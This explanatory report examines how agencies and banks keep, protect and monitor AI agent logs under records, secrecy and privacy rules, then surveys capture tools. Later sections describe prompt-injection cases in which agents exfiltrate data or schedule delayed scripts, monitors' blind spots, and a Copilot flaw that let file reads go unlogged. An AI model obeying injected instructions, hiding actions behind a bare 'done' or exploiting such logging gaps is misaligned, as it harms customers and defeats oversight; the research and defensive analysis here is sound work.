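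The rule on intermediary records is the riskiest for the claimant. The benefits agent's summary of the medical letters is used to create the denial. Under the memo's one-line description of the rule, the agency could destroy the summary as soon as the denial exists, months before the appeal. The schedule itself excludes anything the agency needs as evidence of how it made a decision. The memo omits that condition, so an official who reads only the memo could delete the summary too early.

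### Testing the memo on the benefits agent

The memo lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarizing meetings, and revising documents. In each, a person asks for text and the model supplies it. None involves an agent that opens files by itself or changes anything in an agency's systems.

The benefits agent's work still overlaps with two of these uses, since it summarizes the claimant's file and drafts a denial. The signed denial is clearly a record. The draft and any reasons the agent gave for it are probably records too, because the caseworker relied on the draft to decide the claim, and reliance is one of the six factors. The draft's status is less certain than the denial's because uncirculated preliminary drafts are usually not records, and perhaps only the caseworker saw this one. A saved copy would also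 show if the caseworker signed the draft unchanged.

Suppose the agent also changes the claimant's status in the agency's database from "pending" to "denied". The database entry is part of a record. It is harder to say whether the tool call that changed it is also a record. It resembles one because the agency made the call in the course of public business and controlled the system that carried it out, and someone lost a benefit as a result. But a tool call is also much like a caseworker's click on a button, and agencies don't keep clicks as records. They rely on the database's history, which shows the old status, the new one, the time and the login.

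The agency probably must document a database change made by an agent, but it can usually do so without keeping the tool call. This works only if the database history identifies the agent. If the agent used the caseworker's login, the tool call may be the only evidence that the agent, not the caseworker, made the change, and the agency should keep it.

Under the memo, the case for treating read-only calls as records is weaker, because they change nothing and nobody circulates them. But the claimant needs the record of these calls most, because it shows which medical letters the agent opened. A caseworker who read the file can testify about it at the appeal, but a model can't, so without a log there may be no way to find out what it read.

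### A log that is gone before anyone needs it

If an agency's log becomes a record only when someone captures it for an investigation, the log may be deleted first. Suppose the agency's AI platform deletes logs after 30 days and the claimant appeals on day 50. Nobody had a reason to investigate during the first 30 days, so the agency could treat the log as a non-record and let it expire without breaking any rule in the memo's passage on audit trails. The agency also decides whether to capture a log in time, even when its own conduct is in question.

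One reply is that the agency has a duty to document its work from the start. Under 44 U.S.C. 3101, agencies must make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of, among other things, their decisions and essential transactions. Under the memo, an agency's policies on AI materials must also protect the rights of people its actions affect and allow proper scrutiny by Congress. These duties apply even without an investigation. An agency that uses an AI agent to draft denials should therefore decide in advance which parts of each session it needs, and those parts are "appropriate for preservation" even if the platform would otherwise delete them.

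This reply is right but incomplete, because adequate documentation need not include a complete log. The agency could argue that the claimant's file and a denial letter with reasons are sufficient, as they would be if a caseworker had done all the work. Those documents might reveal a bad reason for the denial, but not that the agent never opened one of the letters.

### Separate duties to keep security logs

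Federal cybersecurity rules fill part of this gap because they require logs whether or not anyone investigates. Until May 2026, the main rule was OMB memorandum M-21-31, from 2021, which typically required agencies to keep logs in readily available storage for 12 months and in cheaper archives for another 18. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14; Vought, 2026) rescinded it immediately. Vought gives cost as a reason and criticizes the old rule for making agencies keep vast quantities of data "without clear utility".

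Agencies must now keep their logs immediately searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. The logs must be enough to determine which identity performed an operation and which items were accessed, modified or destroyed. The rule also covers systems that contractors run for an agency. It does not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so it may not cover some of the Pentagon's AI agents.

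This helps the claimant more than the general duty to document decisions does. If the agency logs access to each medical letter, an entry for every letter the agent opened should remain for a year, and a missing entry would suggest that the agent skipped that letter. But the "identity" may again be the caseworker's login, and a year may be too short if the appeal reaches a court.

On 20 August 2026, one day before the National Archives' memo, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture, which agencies must follow. According to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), it tells agencies to log users' prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, the model's outputs, and agents' decisions and actions. Barmettler writes for Swish, a company that sells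 assessments of agencies' readiness for the new rules. If this description is accurate, security staff should be logging much of the content that the National Archives' memo would let an agency delete.

The architecture also provides for redaction and limits on what agencies collect. M-26-14 had instructed CISA to include guidance on keeping logs from unlawfully capturing or exposing data. But if agencies remove too much, they cannot use the log to reconstruct events. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports CISA's warning that a fully connected log source can still fail in a real incident, for instance because it supplies only summaries.

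Most of the requirements are still being phased in. Agencies had to submit logging plans by 18 November, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*. By 18 December they must reach the first level of a maturity scale, which requires the specified logs to be available for only half of the hardware and software in a system. The advanced level, with 90% coverage, is due in July 2027. Under the old rule, 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline for the advanced level, the Government Accountability Office found in December 2023.

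### Whether security logs are records

The security rules also complicate the National Archives' position on audit trails. Its memo treats a log that sits unused in an AI system as a non-record, but its GRS 3.2 lists cybersecurity event logs as records without requiring an investigation first. The two documents are easiest to reconcile if a log's status depends on where it goes. A log that the AI platform merely stores isn't yet a record, but a copy sent to the agency's security center probably is one from the start, because the agency has captured it and staff there use it in official business by monitoring it every day.

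If so, the agency can't delete it after a year just because M-26-14 requires keeping it only that long. The National Archives explains that only an approved schedule, not an OMB memo, can authorize destroying records. The schedule for event logs allows destruction after 30 months, but it defines those logs as the ones required by M-21-31, which is no longer in effect. The Archives' explanatory page still referred to the old memo in early December 2026. An agency that wants to delete its logs after a year should first find another schedule that covers them or apply for its own.

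### Stricter rules in the Army and in Washington State

Agencies can set stricter rules for themselves. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), a memo from its chief information officer, requires the people responsible for AI systems to ensure that "all user interactions", including prompts, are kept as official records. It covers platforms on which staff build software with little or no code, so it would also apply to many agents. The Army issued the memo a year before the National Archives' guidance, and its starting point is nearly the opposite.

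The Army memo is inconsistent, however. It says to keep everything as a record, but then requires system owners to identify which parts of an exchange qualify as records and document their reasons, which would be unnecessary if everything already qualified. The most plausible way to follow both instructions is to capture everything first and sort it later, which at least ensures that the log exists when someone needs it. But the memo also tells personnel to minimize data collection, and a system that captures every prompt and response will inevitably store a lot of personal information that doesn't belong in any record.

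State law can be even broader. Washington State's Public Records Act, which governs public access rather than how long agencies keep records, covers any writing about the conduct of government that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained", so retention alone is enough. In 2025, journalists at Cascade PBS and KNKX used the law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. If the benefits agency belonged to Washington State, its agent log would be a public record as soon as the agency saved it, and only exemptions for confidential information would keep the claimant's medical details private.

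## What confidentiality rules protect, and why they reach the log

The exemptions in Washington State's public records law protect the claimant's medical details from outsiders who ask for them. Keeping data confidential usually involves more than that. The phrase covers four duties, which come from different laws:

- Not disclosing data to outsiders. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* forbids a bank, with a few exceptions, to disclose suspicious activity reports (SARs) or anything else that would show that one exists.
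- Limiting access inside the institution to people who need it. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule applies to mortgage lenders and many other financial firms that aren't banks. Its main section, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Elements*, requires a firm to limit users to the customer information "that they need to perform their duties and functions".
- Keeping data in a certain place. Since 2018, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India.
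- Deleting data in time. The Safeguards Rule gives a firm two years to dispose of customer information after last using it to serve that customer, again with exceptions.

An institution can breach any one of these duties through its agent log while complying with the other three. Suppose a bank stores its log in the right country, lets only the fraud team open it and deletes each session after a year. An outsider still gets the data if an analyst sends an excerpt to the company that made the agent's software to get a fault fixed. If the bank lets all its programmers search the log, nothing leaves the bank, but hundreds of people can read about Maria Keller without needing to. A backup in another country can break a location rule even if nobody opens it. If the bank never deletes old sessions, it can break a deletion rule however well it guards the files.

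### Suspicious activity reports

SAR secrecy is unusual because it covers a report's existence as well as its contents. The underlying statute, 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2), bars a bank, its staff and its contractors from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it, according to the text in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013). The regulation also forbids disclosure to almost everyone else. Broker-dealers have a nearly identical rule.

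This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to most of Keller's session. A bank may disclose the underlying facts, transactions and documents, as long as nobody involved finds out about the report. The account query is therefore ordinary customer data. But the file name in the log entry for the saved draft, "SAR_Keller_draft", may itself reveal a report.

A bank should treat a draft SAR's file name as secret, whatever the analyst decides to do with the draft. The regulation defines a SAR as a report filed with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), so a bank could argue that a draft isn't one. But FINRA's *Confidentiality Requirements for Suspicious Activity Reports* (2024), guidance for people involved in arbitration, also prohibits disclosing that a firm did *not* file a report. If banks could confirm every case in which they filed nothing, their silence in the remaining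 cases would reveal that they had filed.

The duty to keep supporting documents makes this harder, because it may cover Keller's whole session file. A bank must identify such documents as support for a SAR, and anyone who sees that label on the session file can tell that the SAR exists. The file then needs the same protection as the SAR, though it is mostly ordinary customer data.

FinCEN (2010) suggests that institutions protect suspicious activity reports (SARs) by limiting access to people who need to know and by logging who opens the reports. The resulting log is a list of SARs, so the bank has to restrict access to the log as well.

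It is unclear whether the AI vendor may see any of this. The regulation's exceptions cover law enforcement, regulators and some sharing within a bank's corporate structure, but don't mention vendors. However, FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) lists contractors among those who must keep SARs secret, which would be pointless if no contractor could lawfully have one. A bank can argue that its AI vendor is such a contractor. This argument is more convincing if the bank hired the vendor to work on SARs than if the vendor rents out a general-purpose model and may not know that the model processed Keller's draft.

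### Confidential supervisory information

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is what a bank regulator writes or collects when it supervises a bank, such as examination reports and letters about the bank's weaknesses. If a bank's compliance team has an agent read an examination report and draft a plan to fix the problems the examiners found, the agent's log then contains passages from the report.

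For banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* treats any portion of a document that "contains or would reveal" confidential supervisory information (CSI) as CSI, so a single line of a log can qualify. Under the Code, CSI also remains the Federal Reserve's property, so the bank doesn't fully control its own log.

Whether the bank may send such information to an AI vendor depends on its regulator. The Federal Reserve allows it if the vendor needs the information to provide its service, has a written contract, and agrees in writing to keep the information confidential and use it for nothing else. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) dropped the requirement to ask for approval first. The bank must keep a written record of what it discloses to vendors and show it to the Federal Reserve on request.

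The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Persons and entities with access to OCC information* (2024), a bank needs the OCC's approval to share OCC information unless the recipient is one of its own officers or employees, a lawyer, an auditor or a consultant who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A company that rents out a language model isn't obviously a consultant. A neighboring section forbids some recipients from copying the information without authorization. An agent could hardly comply, because whenever it reads a document, the program that runs it copies that document into the session.

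The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, also generally requires prior approval for certain third parties, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

Both agencies proposed looser rules in the summer of 2026. Under the plan from OCC (2026), a bank could share CSI with a service provider without approval on four conditions:

- The provider is incorporated in the United States or a US territory.
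- It has a business need for the information.
- It has a formal agreement or written contract with the bank.
- It has signed a confidentiality agreement that meets the OCC's standards.

The bank would also have to log the general categories of information it discloses. The FDIC's proposal covers service providers too. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* points out that the two lists of permitted recipients partly overlap. The comment period for the OCC's proposal closed on 5 October. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

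The OCC's proposal defines disclosure to include any action or inaction that "causes or permits access". Under that definition, a bank that leaves an examination report in an agent log that a vendor's staff can open has disclosed the report, even if none of them reads it.

Documents that a bank creates for its own business purposes aren't CSI while they remain in the bank's possession, although a copy that the OCC obtains through supervision is. An ordinary agent log would therefore not become CSI in the bank's hands just because an examiner took a copy. But if the examiner asked the bank to write a report on what its agents had done, the bank's own copy of that report would be CSI, and the bank could show it to the AI vendor only under the conditions above.

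### Customer data and the 30-day notice

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal law on the privacy of financial customers. According to the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), the act requires financial institutions to explain their privacy practices and protect customer information, and it required several agencies to set the security standards. The SEC's Regulation S-P contains the relevant rules for Keller's brokerage arm.

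The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures to safeguard customer information* defines customer information as "any record containing nonpublic personal information" about a customer. "Record" has a broader meaning here than in the retention rules, so a session file counts whether or not the firm had to keep it. The definition also covers information the firm has received about other institutions' customers, who probably include some of the people who sent Keller money.

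If someone steals the log, the firm generally has to notify the affected customers as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 days after it becomes aware of the breach. The duty covers only "sensitive" information, meaning information whose exposure could create a reasonably likely risk of substantial harm or inconvenience. The firm can skip the notice if it investigates and finds that such harm isn't reasonably likely, but it would struggle to reach that conclusion about a log that contains Keller's transactions and suggests that she is a criminal.

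The firm must have procedures designed to ensure that a vendor that suffers a breach reports it within 72 hours. The firm's 30 days start when the firm becomes aware of the breach, so Keller might hear about it 33 days after the vendor did. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, writes that an AI tool that draws on client data "may qualify" as a service provider under these rules. This seems too cautious for a vendor that deals directly with the firm, because the definition includes any company that receives or processes customer information through its services.

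These rules also give a firm a reason to know exactly who opened its log. If the firm can't tell whose sensitive information an intruder reached, it has to notify everyone whose sensitive information was in the system, except people it can reasonably rule out. A central log of all the fraud team's sessions could contain information about thousands of customers, and a good access log might show that the firm needs to notify only one of them.

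The amended rules have applied to larger firms since 3 December 2025 and to smaller ones since 3 June 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. SEC Regulation S-P* (2026). They regulate how a firm disposes of customer data but don't set a deadline. Saurack suggests that firms treat AI sessions involving customer information as records by default. Firms would then generally archive the sessions with the most customer data for at least three years.

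### Logging and secrecy in the same rule

The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires firms to "monitor and log the activity of authorized users" and to detect unauthorized access to customer information. The same list of safeguards includes need-to-know access, encryption and the two-year limit, so the FTC evidently sees logging as a way to protect customers.

That is right for access logs. An entry showing that an analyst's login opened a borrower's file at 9:03 can help a firm catch a snooping employee, and it reveals little about the borrower. The rule doesn't require the firm to copy the file into the log. If the firm does so anyway to check an agent's reasoning, the copy is customer information too, and the rest of the list applies to it.

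The need-to-know requirement is hard to apply to an agent that works under its user's login, because the agent can open everything the user can. Saurack reports that BNY, a large US bank, has 134 "digital employees", each with its own login and a human manager. A separate login lets a bank give an agent narrower access than its manager has, though it doesn't limit access by itself. It also makes clear in the log which of the two opened a file.

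Exceptions weaken the two-year limit. A firm may keep information longer if another law requires it, if the firm has a legitimate business purpose, or if "targeted disposal is not reasonably feasible" because of how the firm stores the information. A firm that mixes thousands of customers' data in one log, with no way to delete a single entry, could cite its own poor design as a reason to keep the data. The rule limits this somewhat by requiring firms to review their retention policies periodically and minimize unnecessary retention.

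### Tax information and the Privacy Act

Federal tax law protects tax returns and nearly all other information the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has about a person's taxes. Other agencies can receive some of this data, for example to check the income of people who apply for benefits. Under section 6103(p)(4) of the tax code, these agencies must protect the data, and the IRS can stop sharing it with an agency that misuses it or has inadequate safeguards, as the IRS's *Tax Information Security Guidelines* (2007) explains.

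The same provision requires these agencies to keep permanent records of their requests for tax data and of any disclosures. If the benefits agent looks up the claimant's income, the agency must be able to show that it made the request. It can do that without recording the income figure in the log, which would create another copy to protect.

The IRS avoids part of the problem by keeping protected data out of generative AI tools. Its February 2026 policy on developing and using AI, IRS (2026), forbids staff to enter taxpayer information or any personally identifiable information into them, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). If staff comply, their prompts don't expose this data to the vendor or add it to the log. But the ban also rules out using AI agents for most casework, such as checking tax returns, because that work requires taxpayer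 information.

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to federal agencies more generally. It restricts disclosure from a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or other identifier. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the agency must actually retrieve information this way, not merely be able to. A log that staff search only by date may therefore fall outside the definition, but it probably comes under the Act once reviewers routinely look up sessions by claimant, as they would to handle appeals.

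The Act allows disclosure within an agency to employees who need the information for their duties. The agency must record the date, nature, purpose and recipient of most disclosures outside it. It may also keep only personal information that is relevant and necessary to its work, so it could more easily justify logging which medical letters the agent opened than keeping a second copy of every letter.

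### Erasure and mandatory retention in Europe

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organization erase their data on certain grounds, for instance that it no longer needs the data for its original purpose. US federal law doesn't generally give bank customers this right. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organizations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose (data minimization) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

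Suppose a German bank's credit-scoring agent turns down an applicant, who then asks the bank to erase the agent's log. Once the AI Act's logging duties begin in December 2027, the bank will have to keep the required logs for at least six months. Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception for data that an organization needs to comply with a legal obligation, so the bank can refuse to erase those entries.

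But the exception covers only data needed to meet the obligation. The AI Act doesn't require the log to contain the applicant's whole file, so a bank that copied the file into the log needs another reason to keep that copy. It may have one, because Article 17 also exempts data needed for legal claims.

The exception for legal obligations applies only to obligations under EU law or the law of a member state. If the German bank stores the log because US rules require its brokerage arm in New York to keep it, the exception doesn't apply. The bank might still argue that it continues to need the data, so the applicant has no ground for erasure. If that argument fails, the bank may have to break one country's law to comply with the other's.

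### Payment data that has to stay in India

The Reserve Bank of India's 2018 rule covers full transaction details, including the information in payment messages. A company may process a payment abroad, but the central bank's 2019 guidance requires it to then delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. In July 2021 the central bank barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India because it hadn't complied with the rule. The central bank lifted the ban in June 2022.

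Suppose a payment company's agent investigates a failed transfer in Mumbai, and the company keeps the session log on a server in Virginia for 30 days. The original data never left India's official systems, and perhaps only two authorized employees can open the log. The company has probably still broken the central bank's rule on where payment data can be stored, because the log contains a copy of the transaction. The central bank made the rule to give itself unrestricted supervisory access to payment data, so the limit on where the log can be kept is itself meant to help oversight.

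### The argument that oversight breaches confidentiality

With so many restrictions, it is tempting to conclude that nobody can oversee an agent without breaking one of them. The argument goes as follows:

1. Overseeing an agent requires an account of what it did.
2. Nobody can give that account without including protected data.
3. The account has to reach people or places that aren't entitled to the data.

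Therefore, overseeing an agent breaches confidentiality.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for questions about an agent's conduct. It would be false if people could judge an agent's work from its results alone, and sometimes they can. Keller's supervisor can find a wrong figure by comparing the draft report with her account history, without knowing how the agent produced the figure. But the draft doesn't show whether the agent also sent the history to someone else, or when the bank first detected the suspicious transfers. The detection date matters because the bank normally has 30 days from then to file a SAR.

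Premise 2 would be false if the overseer could answer their question using only facts that no rule protects. Whether they can depends on the question. A list of opened files may show that the benefits agent skipped a medical letter, but not that it misunderstood one. Even a list like this can contain protected data, as the SAR file name shows.

Premise 3 would be false if the overseer already had a right to the data and could see it where the institution lawfully keeps it. Both conditions often hold. Keller's supervisor needs her account history to do the job, and the SAR regulation expressly lets a bank show reports to the regulators that examine it for compliance with the anti-money-laundering rules. Examiners don't necessarily need their own copy either. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that the bank regulators said in July 2026 they would limit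 how they send and store highly sensitive supervisory information and use alternatives such as on-site reviews.

An institution can also make premise 3 false by contract. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, a vendor that signs the right agreement becomes entitled to the CSI it needs for its work. This settles the legal question, but the information is still on another company's servers, where someone could steal it.

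The argument is less convincing when it specifies the overseer, because the conclusion follows only if the same overseer needs protected data (premise 2) and has no right to it (premise 3). Premise 2 is most plausible for a supervisor who has to check the agent's reasoning, but that supervisor is usually entitled to the data. Premise 3 is most plausible for an outside security company, but it can often do its job with metadata. An AI vendor that looks for misuse of its model can meet both conditions, because it may have to read a session to tell whether someone is investigating a fraud or planning one.

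## What endpoint telemetry captures of an agent's work

An outside security company can work from metadata only if someone recorded the right events. A bank can capture an agent's activity in four places: the operating system of the device, the agent application, a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the AI vendor's servers. No single one of them captures everything that happened in the Keller session.

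| Capture point | What it shows of the Keller session | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The agent program started under the analyst's login, saved "SAR_Keller_draft" and connected to the database, the AI vendor, the search company and the mail server | The instruction, the query and the text of the draft |
| Agent application | Each prompt and tool call, its outcome, and who or what approved it; the text only if the bank turns that on | What scripts and other programs do once the agent has started them |
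| Gateway | The query with Keller's customer number, the search words, the e-mail, and what each tool returned | The analyst's instruction, and any tool that bypasses the gateway |
| Vendor's servers | The text that went to and from the model | Anything on the laptop that never reached the model |

### Endpoint detection tools and gateways

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools are security tools that record which programs start on a device, which files those programs open or change, and which addresses they connect to. Many banks and agencies already run them on every laptop. EDR tools work from outside the agent, so they can record a script that the agent's own log leaves out. However, the agent encrypts its traffic to the model, so an ordinary EDR tool shows that the laptop contacted the AI vendor but not what it sent.

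EDR tools also miss work that an agent does outside the operating system they monitor. For example, when a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs on the user's computer, it reads and writes files there directly but executes code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the device's other programs. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that EDR tools can't see inside the virtual machine. *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper*, documentation from the endpoint security company Elastic, mentions the same limit. Most new sessions run on Anthropic's servers, because that is now the default, and the bank's EDR tools can't monitor those either.

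The separation limits the damage that faulty or malicious code can do to the laptop, but it also means a bank can't assume its existing security software covers a new agent.

A gateway is a program that receives an agent's tool calls and passes them on to the tools. TrueFoundry, which sells one, advertises "a full audit trail for every tool call", whichever agent the staff use. This can be true only of calls that go through the gateway. If the Keller agent queries the database through the gateway but saves the draft with its built-in file tool, the gateway has no entry for the file. The bank can close part of this gap by giving the database password to the gateway instead of the agent. A gateway may also store what the tools return, which would create another copy of Keller's account history.

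### Connecting system events to the agent's instructions

Suppose the Keller agent read a web page containing a hidden instruction to e-mail the account history to an outside address, an attack known as prompt injection. An EDR tool would record a connection to the mail server, as in a normal session. A log of tool names and outcomes would record a successful e-mail. Neither would show that the instruction came from the web page rather than the analyst.

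Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a tool that tries to connect the two kinds of evidence. It relies on eBPF, a feature of Linux that runs small programs inside the core of the operating system whenever a chosen event occurs. The tool works in four steps:

1. It copies the agent's messages to the model just before the laptop encrypts them, and the replies just after the laptop decrypts them.
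2. It records which programs the agent starts, which files they open and which addresses they contact.
3. It links a reply to the events that followed. It looks for programs that descend from the agent, for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and for file names, addresses or commands that appear in both.
4. It gives the combined account to a second language model, which judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

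In one test of AgentSight, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged the 521 events it recorded into 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. Across three coding tasks, monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. The evaluation consists of a few case studies, so it doesn't establish how often the second model misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

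The method has trouble with delayed actions. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent is made to set up a script that the computer's scheduler runs an hour later. By then the agent may have closed, and the script's process doesn't descend from the agent's. A bank could have the same problem without an attacker. If the fraud team's agent scheduled a script to export flagged accounts every night, each export would look like an ordinary scheduled task.

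AgentLoupe therefore gives each new prompt a number and labels everything the agent touches with it. The number passes to each program the agent starts, each file it writes, and each program that later opens one of those files. In the test, the tool traced the delayed script back to the exchange with the model that had produced it. It also traced a case in which one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file and a later session followed it.

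This is an improvement, but the evidence for it is thin. Bao and colleagues tested only two cases and haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. They write that AgentSight can't trace either case, which follows from its design, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. The labels also add more overhead, slowing the agent by 4.5% to 8%.

Both tools solve the problem by reading the decrypted conversation. On the analyst's laptop, they would capture Keller's account history and pass it to another model for analysis. If an outside vendor ran that model, the bank would have to justify a second disclosure in order to monitor the first.

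*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not reading prompts. Its tool marks programs and files that the agent has influenced and follows the marks, which adds 0.2% to 3.5% to running time. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of events between separate programs that was missing from the application's log. But it follows only programs and ordinary files. In the Keller session, it could show which program later opened the draft, but not the database query or the e-mail. It also deliberately marks too much. For example, when a program started by the agent finishes, the tool marks the program that launched it, whether or not any data passed between them.

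The researchers built all three tools for Linux, while a fraud analyst's laptop more likely runs Windows, so banks can't simply install them today.

### How Claude Cowork's coverage changed

Cowork shows how much a commercial product's coverage can change in a few months. In late March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork activity was missing from audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API, which lets a customer's compliance staff retrieve records of what employees did with Claude. Cowork kept its conversation history on each user's computer, where administrators couldn't manage or export it centrally. For customers that needed audit trails for compliance, the advice was "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

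Cowork was nevertheless on by default for organizations, so a bank's administrators had to find this page and switch the product off. Syracuse University's security review *Claude Cowork* called the missing coverage the most critical concern, because the university would have had no central view of which files Cowork accessed or what it did.

Customers could already export event data from Cowork through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, but Anthropic warned that this didn't replace audit logging for compliance. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* still listed the same three gaps in June.

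In August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced server-hosted transcripts of Cowork sessions for Enterprise plan customers. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security products, dates the change to 26 August and reverses the company's earlier advice. According to the guide, the exported audit log still contains no Cowork events. A bank that searches only that log could wrongly conclude that nobody uses Cowork.

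### Cowork's telemetry events

Anthropic's reference page for Cowork monitoring lists six main types of event. If the fraud team had used Cowork, Keller's session would have produced at least fifteen of them:

| Event | When Cowork logs it | Number in the Keller session |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | The user submits a prompt | 1 |
| `api_request` | The program calls the model | 5 |
| `tool_decision` | A person, a setting or an automatic check allows or blocks a tool call | 4 |
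| `tool_result` | A tool finishes | 4 |
| `assistant_response` | The model completes a reply that includes text | At least 1 |
| `api_error` | A call to the model fails | 0 |

All events from one prompt carry the same `prompt.id`. A reviewer who filters for it gets the analyst's instruction and everything the agent did in response. The reviewer should sort the events by time as well as sequence number, because the numbering restarts when a paused session resumes.

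The `otlpContentCapture` setting controls how much text the events contain. The bank can switch on prompts, model responses and tool details separately, although events with prompt text also carry the responses by default. Tool details include file paths, commands, web addresses and search patterns. If the bank doesn't configure the setting, current versions of the desktop application send only metadata, but some older versions also send content. A bank with a mix of versions may therefore collect Keller's name from one laptop and not from another. Setting an explicit empty list stops content from being sent on every version that supports the setting.

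Even metadata-only events include some revealing facts. They always carry the paths of the folders a user connects to a session. If the fraud team keeps a folder for each case, a path such as "SAR/Keller" goes to the monitoring system, where security staff with no right to know about the report can read it. On deployments that Anthropic hosts, events also carry the user's e-mail address. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* adds that an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it. Anthropic leaves customers to filter out such details when the events arrive.

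The setting also doesn't cover sessions that employees start on the web or on a phone, or scheduled tasks in the cloud. These send only metadata, so an analyst who moves from the laptop to a browser can drop out of the bank's content log without intending to.

Even when the bank turns on tool details, the telemetry records only facts such as size and success about what a tool returned, according to a comparison in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. It also shortens the tool inputs. The bank's monitoring system could therefore receive the query with Keller's number and part of the draft, but not the account history the draft is based on. This helps confidentiality, because the account history is the most sensitive part of the session.

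### Cowork's server-side transcripts

The transcripts in the Compliance API contain much more, including the prompts, the model's responses, the tool calls and the text that the tools returned. When a session runs on a user's computer, Anthropic creates the transcript from the requests that reach its servers, so the bank doesn't have to install anything. The process doesn't mask passwords or personal data.

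The same documentation warns that these transcripts show what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device." If the agent started a script that copied files elsewhere and reported only "done", the transcript would contain the command and the word "done". The transcripts also leave out:

- the model's thinking, which is text that some models write before they answer
- the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for the model
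- images, PDFs and other content that isn't plain text, including the results of some web searches

In the Keller session, the agent searched the web for a small company that had paid her, and its conclusion may rest on what it found. If the search results are missing, a reviewer can see the search terms and the conclusion but can't check whether the results support it.

By default, Anthropic keeps the transcripts of sessions on users' computers for six years. A customer can set its own period, but according to Anthropic's training course for administrators, a single period applies to the whole organization. This is a poor fit for a bank, where the fraud team may need to keep a session for five years to support a suspicious activity report, while another department has no reason to keep customer data for more than a month. The course suggests exporting whatever must be kept longer to the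 customer's own archive. A bank can do this, but it creates another copy of the data.

Some customers can't get these transcripts at all, or get them only in part:

- Anthropic provides no transcript of a session on a user's computer if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR), a vendor's promise not to store prompts and responses after answering.
- Cowork has no Compliance API when a customer runs it through another provider such as Amazon or Google, according to Harmonic Security.
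- Sessions on users' computers that ended before the customer switched on the Compliance API don't appear, and nobody can add them later.
- As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* excluded public sector organizations on the Enterprise plan.

Most of these exclusions affect the institutions that try hardest to protect their data. A bank that negotiates ZDR, or runs the model through its own cloud account, reduces what Anthropic holds about Keller but loses the most complete account of what the agent did. It then has to build its own log from telemetry, a gateway or the session files. If it does, the arrangement is reasonable, because the content stays in the bank's custody. The worst outcome is that the bank turns off the vendor's copy and never creates its own.

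### Microsoft's missing audit entries

Microsoft took a different approach with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. When Copilot reads a file for an employee, the customer's ordinary audit log records a `CopilotInteraction` entry instead of the one for a person opening a file. A reviewer can therefore tell Copilot's access from a person's without reading any content.

In July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio found that the audit log entry was sometimes missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that if a user asked Copilot to summarize a file but not to link to it, Copilot produced the summary and the log showed no access to the file. An employee could use this method to read confidential files unnoticed. The researcher found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, so honest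 users probably triggered it too.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Pistachio that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It issued no public vulnerability number and said it had no plans to notify customers. According to Pistachio, the technology chief of another security company, Zenity, had reported the problem a year earlier. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records no direct harm, but this is weak reassurance because the evidence of any harm would have been in the missing log entries.

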